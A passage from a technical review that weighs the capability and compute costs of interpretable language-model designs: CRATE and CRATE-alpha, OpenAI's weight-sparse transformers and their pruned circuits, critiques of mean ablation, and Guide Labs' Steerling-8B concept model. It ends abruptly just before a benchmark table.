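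The models had equal depth, width and training text, but not equal parameters or compute. A CRATE layer has half the parameters of a GPT-2 layer, partly because it uses the same dictionary to encode a vector and to rebuild it. Having fewer parameters may account for some of the gap. But the code that Bai and Ma print multiplies by the dictionary five times per layer, while an ordinary MLP needs two multiplications of that size. In total, the 12-layer CRATE does about 1.6 times as many multiplications by weights per token as GPT-2, or 1.3 times as many if the code reuses a product that it now calculates twice. The usual estimate of training compute, 6ND, would understate CRATE's compute because it assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token. An equal-compute comparison would probably show a larger penalty.

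Bai and Ma suspect that the sparse-coding step causes CRATE's higher loss. GPT-2's MLP adds its output to a residual stream, which carries the rest of the information forward. The sparse-coding step in their version of CRATE has to preserve more, because the next layer receives only what the dictionary reconstructs from the code. This helps interpretability because no information can bypass the neurons. It also helps explain why CRATE's codes were less sparse than GPT-2's neuron activations.

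### Whether the neurons became more readable

Bai and Ma scored neurons with an automated method developed at OpenAI, much like the one used to test MoE-X. Mistral-7B explained each neuron from passages that strongly activated it, and LLaMA-2-7B used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a set of passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, with 100% being perfect.

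They ran the test in three ways. The mixed test combined passages that strongly activated the neuron with random ones, and the random test used only random passages. The third test, based on Anthropic's version, used excerpts of at most eight tokens, mostly drawn from the neuron's whole range of activations. Each cell in the table gives CRATE's average score, then GPT-2's.

| Layers | Mixed test | Random test | Short excerpts |
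|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9%; 8.8% | 4.8%; 8.9% | 10.1%; 14.2% |
| 2 | 8.1%; 4.2% | 7.0%; 2.0% | 11.4%; 10.2% |
| 3 | 9.1%; 3.6% | 8.4%; 1.4% | 11.2%; 9.2% |
| 6 | 8.0%; 5.4% | 6.4%; 3.1% | 10.4%; 8.5% |
| 12 | 6.8%; 6.3% | 5.1%; 2.7% | 8.9%; 8.7% |

Bai and Ma's headline result, an improvement of up to 103%, comes from the random test at six layers. The relative gain on that test was even larger at two and three layers, where GPT-2 scored close to zero. At 12 layers, CRATE scored nearly twice as high as GPT-2 on the random test but only 7% higher on the mixed test and 3% higher on short excerpts. With one layer, GPT-2 scored higher on all three tests.

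All the scores are low. A correlation of 6% means that an explanation accounts for less than 1% of the variation in a neuron's activity, so doubling a score from 3% to 6% does not make a neuron understandable. CRATE's lead also depends on which model does the guessing. When Bai and Ma replaced LLaMA-2-7B with a version ten times larger, the lead on the mixed test almost vanished at two layers, fell from 4.6 points to 1.6 at three, and hardly changed at six.

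They did rule out two simple explanations for CRATE's higher scores: that a weaker model might have simpler neurons, and that CRATE has fewer parameters. When the 12-layer CRATE's loss improved from 2.38 to 2.29, its score on the mixed test rose slightly, from 6.6% to 6.8%. The 12-layer CRATE and the six-layer GPT-2 both have about 81 million parameters, and CRATE scored higher on every test, though by only 0.4 points on short excerpts.

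If each of CRATE's neurons already had one meaning, a sparse autoencoder would have little to separate. Yet on short excerpts, autoencoders raised CRATE's scores by a total of 34.8 points across six layers of the small models, almost as much as the 38.1 points they added for GPT-2. On the mixed test, they lowered CRATE's scores and raised GPT-2's. Bai and Ma take the smaller gains as evidence that CRATE's representations are already better, but the short-excerpt result suggests that its neurons still mix many meanings.

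### What CRATE-alpha gave up to improve

The original CRATE barely improved at classifying images as it got larger. *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites accuracies of 70.8% for the base model and 71.3% for the large one on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The paper introduces CRATE-alpha, which changes the sparse-coding half of the layer in three ways. In a matched comparison of base models, CRATE-alpha raised accuracy from 68.5% to 76.5%.

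| Change | Accuracy gained | Departure from the original derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as many dictionary directions, and two ISTA steps | 5.3 points | The directions can't all be at right angles |
| A separate dictionary for the output | 2.0 points | The output no longer rebuilds the vector that the code describes |
| A residual connection around the block | 0.7 points | Information can bypass the neurons |

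Yang, Li and colleagues maintain that CRATE-alpha is still mathematically interpretable. They say the layer first finds sparse patterns in a vector and then uses them to refine it. This description is reasonable but looser than the original claim that each half of the layer approximates a step in optimizing a stated objective.

The changes also bring the design much closer to an ordinary transformer. With two separate dictionaries, the block has the same number of weights as a standard MLP. If it took one ISTA step instead of two, it would be a standard MLP with ReLU neurons that all share a fixed threshold. Much of the recovered accuracy may therefore come from undoing the restrictions that distinguish CRATE from an ordinary transformer.

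CRATE-alpha improved with size. Its best base model reached 83.2% accuracy and its best large model 85.1%, after training on a bigger image collection than the original CRATE. Ordinary vision transformers remained ahead. A base model scored 84.0%, against 81.2% for the base CRATE-alpha that used the same patch size. At the largest size, an ordinary model also beat CRATE-alpha, which scored 72.3% on ImageNet without having trained on it. Yang, Li and colleagues tested interpretability by checking how well a model's internal features outlined objects without being trained to do so. On a scale of 0 to 100, the large CRATE-alpha scored 1.4, the base version 1.1 and an ordinary base model 0.4. Larger models kept this property, but the scores are very low, and the test doesn't measure whether each neuron has one meaning.

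These results can't be carried over to language. Accuracy on 1,000 categories doesn't convert into nats or a compute multiplier, and a model can sort photographs well without storing the many rare facts that help to predict text. Yang, Li and colleagues also ran a small language experiment on web text, and there the gap was much wider:

| Model | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 2.85 |
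| CRATE | 60 million | 3.37 |
| CRATE-alpha, small | 57 million | 3.28 |
| CRATE-alpha, base | 120 million | 3.14 |

At nearly equal parameter count, CRATE-alpha's loss was 0.29 nats (10%) higher than GPT-2's. By the simple scaling rule, an ordinary transformer could reach CRATE-alpha's loss with about a fifth of GPT-2's compute. These figures overstate the penalty, because the researchers ran out of time and stopped the base model at 55% of its planned training and the small one at 80%. Because the two models stopped at different points, we also can't tell from them whether the gap shrinks with size. The researchers didn't score the neurons of their language models. Bai and Ma's scores come from a version of CRATE with a single dictionary and no residual connection around it, so they don't measure how readable CRATE-alpha's neurons are.

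## Transformers with almost all weights set to zero

Gates and sparse codes limit how many neurons are active at once, but each neuron can still take input from every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in the vector). Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI removed connections instead. In their sparsest transformers, 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, so each neuron has few enough connections for a person to trace one by one. The circuits in these models are unusually small and clear, but the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. For comparison, CRATE-alpha's compute multiplier was about 5.

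### How training removes the weights

The design is close to GPT-2's, typically with eight layers and 2,048 channels. Training starts with no restriction on the weights. After each update, the algorithm keeps the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of weights kept shrinks steadily over the first half of training and then stays fixed.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, 0.9, −0.3, 0 and 0, and only two can be nonzero. An update changes them to 0.8, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. The algorithm keeps 0.8 and 0.2 and sets the others to zero. A zero weight can become nonzero again only because training keeps calculating updates for all the weights, including the zeros, which takes a lot of computation.

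The limit also applies to the token embeddings. The only dense part is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which adjusts the final scores based on the most recent token. With this table, the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which, and a person can read the table directly. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries, more than the 0.9 million nonzero weights in the sparsest models of the main scaling experiment.

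The researchers also restrict activations, though much less severely than weights. They keep only the strongest quarter at each step inside a layer. Some restriction improved the combination of low loss and small circuits, but too much made it worse.

Sparse weights discourage superposition because spreading a concept over ten channels, rather than keeping it on one, uses more connections in every neuron that writes or reads it. A neuron in a dense network connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as many more neurons with only a few dozen connections each. Mixture-of-experts models are sparse in a different sense, because nearly all their weights are nonzero.

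All the models were trained on Python code written by other OpenAI models. About 10 billion tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, and another 25 billion were closer to ordinary code. The models' losses on this data can't be compared with losses on web text.

### How pruning finds a circuit

The pruning algorithm measures circuit size on the 20 Python tasks, each of which is a choice between two continuations. It treats the model as a network of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes, and a circuit's size is its number of edges.

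1. The algorithm gives every node an on-off switch, with the same setting for all prompts and all tokens.
2. It freezes each switched-off node at its average activation over the training text, a procedure called mean ablation.
3. It adjusts the switches to reduce the loss on the task and the number of nodes left on.
4. It finds the number of nodes at which the loss reaches the target of 0.15, a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

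Pruning has many settings, and the first attempts usually gave poor results, so the team ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task. For three tasks, chosen because their circuits looked simple, they then spent about a day per circuit removing unnecessary nodes that pruning had left and checking what the remaining nodes did, all by hand.

### The circuit that closes a string

In Python, text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task remembers which mark came first:

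1. The opening tokens, (" and (', activate two separate residual channels.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer combine these into two new channels. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark. The "quote type" channel is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the last token.
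4. A positive result favours a double closing mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the opening quotation mark gets an attention score of 6 and nine other tokens each get 0. The softmax then gives the mark e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or about 98%, of the attention. The last token therefore receives about +0.98 if the mark is a double quote, whose type channel is +1, and about −0.98 if it is a single quote, whose type channel is −1.

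The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It uses five residual channels, two of which count twice because one layer writes to them and another reads them. The other nodes are the two neurons and the head's query, key and value. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections lie outside the circuit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues think 41 is few enough for someone to find the circuit by following the connections, without this task in mind.

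The output channel is also easy to interpret on ordinary code, where it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. The researchers chose it as a good example, and not every node is as clear.

A second circuit, which decides whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two, provided better evidence that the model's workings were understood. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. This average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 tokens give 0.05, less than a single bracket in a short list. The model should therefore close a long nested list with only one bracket, and it did, even with all of its parts in place. Dense models of similar ability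 made the same mistake. A stray bracket in a comment made the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets.

That circuit would be much harder to find without knowing the task. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers could only partly explain how the model does a third task, tracking whether a variable holds a set or a string.

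### Smaller circuits and higher loss

The main comparison used a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on general code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, whatever level of task performance the researchers required. Because the two models have similar loss, the difference can't come from the sparse model being worse at predicting code.

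Dense models can also have fairly small circuits when size is measured in neurons. Arora and colleagues found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in an ordinary language model with no special training. But each neuron in a dense model has thousands of connections, so a circuit of 100 neurons can still contain a very large number of weights.

Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks its circuits and lowers its loss. A wider model has fewer nonzero weights per neuron, which makes it easier to read, and more freedom in where to put them, which helps prediction. For example, specifying the positions of 1 million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits if the model has 10 million weights in total, and about 11.4 million bits if it has 1 billion.

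Widening a sparse model increases the compute needed to train it, even if the number of nonzero weights stays the same, because training multiplies by full matrices, zeros included. In their plot of the trade-off, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues show that the models in the scaling experiment had 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights but roughly 10 million to 1 billion weights in total. A hundredfold increase in total weights takes about a hundred times as much compute per token, which would also improve a dense model a great deal. The experiment compares sparse models with one another and doesn't show them catching up with dense ones at equal compute.

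### Where the 100- to 1,000-fold cost comes from

The capability cost comes partly from hardware that handles scattered nonzero weights badly and partly from training that makes poor use of the weights it keeps. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues don't say how much each contributes, but their hardware figures allow a rough estimate.

An Nvidia H100 chip does most of its arithmetic in Tensor Cores, which multiply large blocks of numbers at about 989 trillion operations per second. The rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks, so a programmer can either send the full matrix to the Tensor Cores and waste most of the work on zeros, or pick out the nonzero weights and use the slower general-purpose cores.

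The table shows the time each option would take per nonzero weight, relative to the time per weight in a dense model, when 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

| Method | Time per nonzero weight |
|---|---|
| Tensor Cores, multiplying by every zero | 1,000 |
| General-purpose cores, in practice | about 100 |
| General-purpose cores, at full speed | about 16 |

The last figure is 989 divided by 60. The middle one follows from the team's finding that the general-purpose cores were faster only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. At 1%, they do a hundredth of the multiplications in the same time. They presumably fall short of full speed because they have to fetch scattered numbers from memory.

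Multiplying by zeros could thus account for the entire 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute. Whether it does depends on how many nonzero weights and how much training a sparse model needs to match a dense one. If the sparse model needed exactly as many nonzero weights as the dense model has parameters, and the same amount of training text, the hardware's multiplications by zero would account for the whole increase. Better training could reduce both requirements.

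Skipping the zeros speeds up training less than it speeds up running the trained model. The estimate of 6ND training FLOPs covers three multiplications per weight and token: one to make the prediction, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to calculate the weight's update. Sparse weights reduce the work in the first two. The third multiplies two dense matrices, because its result is used to choose which zeroed weights should become nonzero again. Even if the other two took no time, training would be only three times as fast.

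Gradually tightening the limit on nonzero weights also adds computation. About half of the weights are nonzero on average over the first half of training, so even a chip that skipped every zero would do about a quarter of the computation needed to train a dense model over the full run.

The researchers consider some of these problems fundamental and others fixable:

| Source of the cost | Their assessment |
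|---|---|
| Chips process scattered weights less efficiently than dense blocks | Fundamental |
| Many neurons stop contributing during training | Fixable, perhaps by resetting them in a better way |
| Training tries too few choices of which weights to keep | Fixable |
| Every zero needs an update calculation | Probably fixable, by approximating the calculation or spreading it over many steps |
| The optimizer stores running averages for every weight | Open; discarding most of them made training worse |
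| Weights disappear slowly over half of training | Probably fixable; a much faster schedule reached a similar final loss |

The team expects sparse models to remain at a hardware disadvantage even on chips built for them. A dense chip moves whole blocks of weights along fixed paths, but a sparse one needs wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit, and this wiring takes up space that could have held more arithmetic units. A regular pattern with at least two zeros in every group of four weights suits current chips better, but it at most doubles the speed, and the team measured a smaller gain in its tests.

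Ordinary engineering could also make training faster. OpenAI's team put research speed ahead of efficiency, and *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) describes a reimplementation that trained about three times as fast as OpenAI's released code. But even if a sparse model needed no more nonzero weights than a dense one, and its software reached the chip's full speed, it would still take about 16 times as long to run on an H100 as a dense one. The team concludes that nobody will be able to train frontier models this way.

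### Larger models and mixed nodes

The method has also been hard to scale for reasons other than price. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues could not keep their models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they still listed this as a challenge when their paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes the problem in the same terms. The two models behind the circuits above have 118 million and 475 million weights, most of them zero, according to OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*. The team aims to build a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

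A larger sparse model would be harder to read even if it trained well. The method describes behaviour weight by weight, so the circuits for complicated behaviours would be enormous, and people might need AI systems to understand them. The researchers also raise a worse possibility, that capable models do some things in ways that have no simple description.

Some superposition also remains. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts often spread over several nodes that also serve other functions, though much less than in dense models. A small amount of sharing may be useful, in which case more training would not remove it. Alternatively, the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels, whereas sparse autoencoders can have millions of features. Nobody has tested wider models, which would take even more compute.

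Setting weights to zero also doesn't guarantee a simpler model. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular, but not its computation. This result comes from removing weights from an image model, so it doesn't contradict the results for language models that are sparse throughout training, but it is a reason to test the computation directly.

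### Whether the circuits are real

Mean ablation is a weak test of whether a circuit explains the model. Suppose a neuron's activation is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Freezing it at its average, zero, gives it a value it never normally takes. The pruned model may then work for reasons that don't apply to the full model.

A stricter method, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with values they take on other text. Swapping two values that the explanation treats as equivalent should make no difference, and neither should giving a node that supposedly doesn't matter any of its usual values. The circuits that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found meet the first requirement on only some tasks. In early experiments, the second was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test.

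"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" defends mean ablation on the grounds that putting a model in an unnatural state should usually hurt it, which would make circuits look larger, not smaller. It also reports the reverse test, in which removing a circuit's few nodes and leaving everything else intact made the model do far worse on the task.

The first defence overlooks the search. Pruning tries a huge number of combinations and keeps the ones that work, including any that work by accident. Drori showed that this can happen. After training sparse and dense models on simple stories in English, Drori found smaller circuits in the sparse ones on two tasks, and a weaker, less consistent advantage on a third. Several checks then suggested that the circuits were not what the models really used:

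- **A meaningless task.** Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that answered "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, with more than 95% accuracy. The model had no reason to contain such a circuit. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.
- **Missing attention.** In the full model, one head looked back at the name in the sentence. In the pruned model the same head spread its attention evenly, and the circuit worked only because the remaining channels were nearly silent on every other word.
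- **Changed meanings.** One node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.
- **Failure on new cases.** In one task, the right pronoun matched the first of two names. Pruning used only sentences in which the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits did this, and gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. The full model was right 81% of the time on those sentences.

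Normalisation explains part of the problem. When most nodes are off, the final vector is small, and the last normalisation step scales it up, so a few weak nodes can have a strong effect. When Drori fixed the scaling at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They also worked better on new cases in the larger model but worse in the smaller one, so fixing the scaling isn't a complete solution.

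Drori set the removed nodes to zero instead of their averages because that gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The experiments therefore don't show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong. The bracket circuit correctly predicted mistakes by an intact model, which a lucky combination of nodes would be unlikely to do.

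The 16-fold figure is more open to doubt, because the same pruning algorithm measured both the sparse and the dense model and may favour one over the other. Drori's criticism is of the pruning, not of sparse training, and it doesn't show whether sparse models would keep their advantage under a better test. One commenter on the post suggested switching off random or deliberately unfavourable sets of nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination.

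### What individual weights do

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided pruning by removing one weight at a time from an otherwise complete model. For each weight, they found the places in a text where removing it changed the predictions most. A language model then used those places to write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each as a short Python program.

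To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004 and restoring it under the rule cuts that increase to 0.0001, the restoration has recovered 75% of the weight's effect, the minimum needed to pass. The rule must also cover at most half of the text, and restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply must recover no more than 25% of the effect. The rule "the token is import or from" passed almost perfectly for one weight in OpenAI's sparse model.

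The strictest version of the test required a rule to work reliably across ten new text samples. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero MLP weights that passed.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
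| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. By the strictest test, the sparse model's share of explainable weights was about six times the dense model's. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, the conference version of the study, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The abstract of the longer paper gives 12–31%, which matches no column.

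Even in the better sparse model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. These weights may still be meaningful, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and could not express an idea such as "inside an open string" or "this phrase refers to a person". Weights with a larger effect on the loss passed more often, about a quarter of the time in the sparse models. Changing the language model that writes the rules shifted the percentages by up to 30 points but did not change the order of the four models.

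Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that most of a sparse model's parameters are interpretable if one includes the zeros, which do nothing. By that standard, a model with 99% zeros is 99% interpretable before any analysis, so the share of nonzero weights that are interpretable is a more useful figure. A rule also explains only when a weight matters, not what it does. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and its nine input weights have separate rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among others. The rules specify more precisely what the neuron responds to but don't explain what the model does with the result.

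### Bridges to a dense model

Since sparse models need so much compute, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They leave the dense model unchanged and train the sparse model alongside it, with a bridge before every attention layer and every MLP. In each bridge, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's channels, and a decoder translates them back.

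Three terms in the training loss, added to the usual one for predicting text, push the two models to work in the same way:

- The encoder's output should match the sparse model's activations, and the decoder's output should match the dense model's.
- If a calculation starts in the dense model and crosses a bridge to finish in the sparse one, the prediction should match the dense model's.
- The same should hold for a calculation that starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

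Ideally, any mixture of sparse and dense layers would give the same prediction. Two four-layer models allow 256 mixtures, because each of the four attention layers and four MLPs can come from either model. The team trained only on the mixtures that switch from one model to the other once.

To test the bridges, the researchers found a channel in a four-layer sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark. They gave the sparse and dense models a string that opened with a double mark, changed the channel to its value for a single mark, and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they edited a channel that represents whether a line of code should end in a colon, as "while True" does but "return True" doesn't. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less sharply.

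The researchers picked both channels by hand and call the results preliminary. A successful edit shows that the two models store a piece of information in corresponding places, but the dense model could still use it differently. The dense model keeps its full capability, but explaining it requires training the sparse model too.

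## Models that predict through named concepts

In a concept model, people choose a list of concepts before training, and the model learns to express its predictions in terms of them. With a bridge, by contrast, someone still has to work out what each sparse channel means. The largest concept model appears to be Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. Like a Backpack, it turns the last step of prediction into a sum that people can inspect, and an ordinary transformer does everything before that step.

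Guide Labs announced its model's release in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), and in June it introduced Clarity, a product that serves the model to users. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability reduces capability only slightly, and it produced most of the evidence on how much capability is lost.

### From concept bottlenecks to an exact sum

Language models that predict through named concepts are based on concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each named concept applies to the input, then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. A bird classifier might estimate "red wings" and "hooked beak", then use those two estimates to choose a species. A person can read the estimates, correct one and see how the answer changes.

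These models are limited because their list of concepts must contain everything the answer depends on. In language, the next word can depend on grammar, spelling or somebody's name, and no list covers all of that. Later versions that generate data therefore add unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels.

Steerling-8B has 33,732 known concepts and 101,196 unknown ones. Madsen and colleagues placed a concept module between the transformer and the output table:

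1. The transformer processes the text and produces a final vector, h.
2. Two small networks read h and give every concept an activation between 0 and 1. The finished model uses only the 32 known and 128 unknown concepts with the highest activations.
3. Each concept has its own vector. The module multiplies the vectors by their activations and adds them up, which gives k̂ for the known concepts and û for the unknown ones.
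4. It calculates the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, which is the part of h that the concepts leave out.
5. The output table converts k̂ + û + ε into logits.

The output table is linear, so the logit of any token y splits exactly into three parts:

logit(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the row of the table that belongs to y. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vectors have two entries, h is (4, 1), and the row for "verdict" is (1, 1).

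| Part | Activation | Concept's vector | Product | Added to the logit of "verdict" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept, "criminal trials" | 0.9 | (4, 0) | (3.6, 0) | 3.6 |
| Unknown concept | 0.4 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| Residual | – | – | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| Sum | | | (4, 1) | 5.0 |

The concepts supply 4.4 of the 5.0, or 88%. The parts would add up exactly even if the explanation were poor. If the vector for "criminal trials" were (1, −1), that concept would add nothing and the residual would add 4.2, but the total would still be 5.0. The three parts always add up to h, so the output table receives the same vector as it would without the module. The explanation is useful only if the residual is small and the concepts mean what their labels suggest, and training has to bring about both.

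The sum also does not explain the transformer. A person can see that "criminal trials" added 3.6, but not how 32 layers of attention and neurons detected that the passage was about a trial. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of inherent interpretability covers particular questions about an output and is "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head".

### How training gives the concepts their meanings

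Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to produce the labels. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and Atlas grouped the tags into concepts. A smaller model then marked which concepts appear in each of about 11 billion passages of training text.

To check the labels, the company showed nine people lists of words typical of 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses, they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. People later rated names for 34 of the lists without knowing who had written each name. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and human-written names averaged 3.50. Atlas's names therefore fit the word lists well, although many of the lists were unclear.

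Training combines four losses:

- The usual prediction loss.
- A concept loss, which compares the known concepts' activations with the labels. A label marks a whole passage, so the module first estimates the probability that the concept appears anywhere in it. If the activations at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
- A reconstruction loss, which trains the unknown concepts to supply whatever part of h the correct known concepts leave out. This shrinks the residual.
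- An independence loss, which penalises correlation between k̂ and û, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

During the main training run, the reconstruction and independence losses adjusted only the part of the module that handles unknown concepts. The transformer only had to predict text and make the labelled concepts detectable. This constraint is fairly mild, which may explain why capability fell only slightly.

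Two further measures push the model to use its concepts. Dropout randomly removes some of the residual during training, so the model has to rely more on the concepts. Early in training, the module often uses the correct labels in place of its own estimates. This discourages concept leakage, in which, for example, the activation for "sports" also encodes a person's gender.

The unknown concepts get names only after training, if at all. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode (garbled text).

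### What the residual is worth

Madsen and colleagues decided to keep the residual because of an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer. Without the residual, the model's loss was much higher throughout training, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. They also couldn't tell how the drop in performance would grow in larger models.

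The company had earlier reported a much better result for a concept module with no residual. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) trained models of three sizes with and without the module and found that the accuracy curves almost overlapped. They called the cost a "fixed tax".

A change made to save memory may explain the conflict. The later module builds all its unknown concepts' vectors from 256 directions, while the vectors in the 1.5-billion-parameter transformer have 2,304 entries. Unless the known concepts supply the missing directions, the module can't reproduce most of the transformer's output. Madsen and colleagues found that the change did not reduce capability, but they tested it with the residual in place.

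The estimates of capability loss for the current design apply to a model with an unexplained side channel. A model with a strict concept bottleneck would probably lose more capability.

### The scaling study

Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. They ran an IsoFLOP comparison at four compute budgets for each of the four types. All the models used the same web text and peak learning rate. The table gives 90% intervals in brackets.

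| Model | Smallest and largest budget (FLOPs) | Exponent of total loss | Irreducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 6 × 10¹⁸; 10²⁰ | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 10¹⁹; 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸; 10²⁰ | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10¹⁹; 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

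According to the fitted exponents, the concept models' loss falls faster than the baseline's, by an extra 2.3% for every tenfold increase in compute in the autoregressive models and 4.3% in the diffusion models. If those trends continued, the concept models would eventually have lower loss than the ordinary ones. The company describes the cost as "a fixed offset, not a growing tax", but the exponents would be equal if the concept models' loss were always the same percentage above the baseline's.

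Madsen and colleagues don't predict that. They attribute the steeper slopes to the concept library, which stays the same size however small the transformer is and so overloads the small models. Their formulas and parameter counts show how quickly the burden shrinks:

| Transformer's parameters | Module's share of all parameters | Training compute per token, relative to the transformer alone |
|---|---|---|
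| 10 million | 89% | 2.9 |
| 200 million | 38% | 1.31 |
| 1.5 billion | 12% | 1.10 |
| 8 billion | 4% | about 1.03 |

Some of the capability gap at small sizes therefore comes from a fixed overhead that hardly matters at 8 billion parameters. Extra arithmetic probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. By the simple scaling rule, cutting the compute ratio from 1.31 to 1.10 lowers the loss by about 1%, whereas the difference between the two autoregressive exponents amounts to about 3.5% over the concept models' range of budgets. Small transformers may also have trouble fitting tens of thousands of concepts into short vectors.

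The irreducible losses appear to favour the concept models even more, by about 0.7 nats in both pairs. This is hard to believe, because the module passes h on unchanged and so gives the finished model no extra predictive power. Overloaded small models could bend the fitted curve enough to produce this difference. The intervals are also very wide, at 1.1 nats for the autoregressive concept models and 2.3 for the diffusion ones. They are too wide to detect a permanent gap of 0.07 nats, which gave a compute multiplier of 1.55 in the earlier example.

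The compute budgets span a 17-fold range for the ordinary models and a 31-fold range for the concept models, although the paper describes the study as covering three orders of magnitude. The two ranges overlap only from 10¹⁹ to about 10²⁰ FLOPs. Within that overlap, the penalty at equal compute seems to have shrunk. The paper shows losses in graphs and exponents in tables, so the printed results don't yield a compute multiplier.

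### The loss at 8 billion parameters

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens with 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, about 250 times the largest budget in the scaling study. Its measured loss was 2.72 nats. A curve with an irreducible loss term, fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts, predicted 2.61, much closer than the 2.25 predicted by a power law without that term.

An error of 0.11 nats is still large for judging an interpretability penalty. It is about 4% of the loss, or roughly 1.8 times as much compute by the simple scaling rule. The error may have nothing to do with interpretability, since Steerling-8B was trained differently from the small models. For example, about 40% of the text in its main run was synthetic, while the small models trained only on real web pages.

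The curve came from concept models and was used to predict another concept model, so even an exact forecast wouldn't have measured the penalty. Measuring it at this size requires an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model trained the same way on the same data but without the concept module. Madsen and colleagues report no such model and instead compare Steerling-8B with models from other developers.

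### Recomputing the benchmark gap

According to the paper, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table compares average scores on seven tests for the base model and on six for the version trained to follow instructions.

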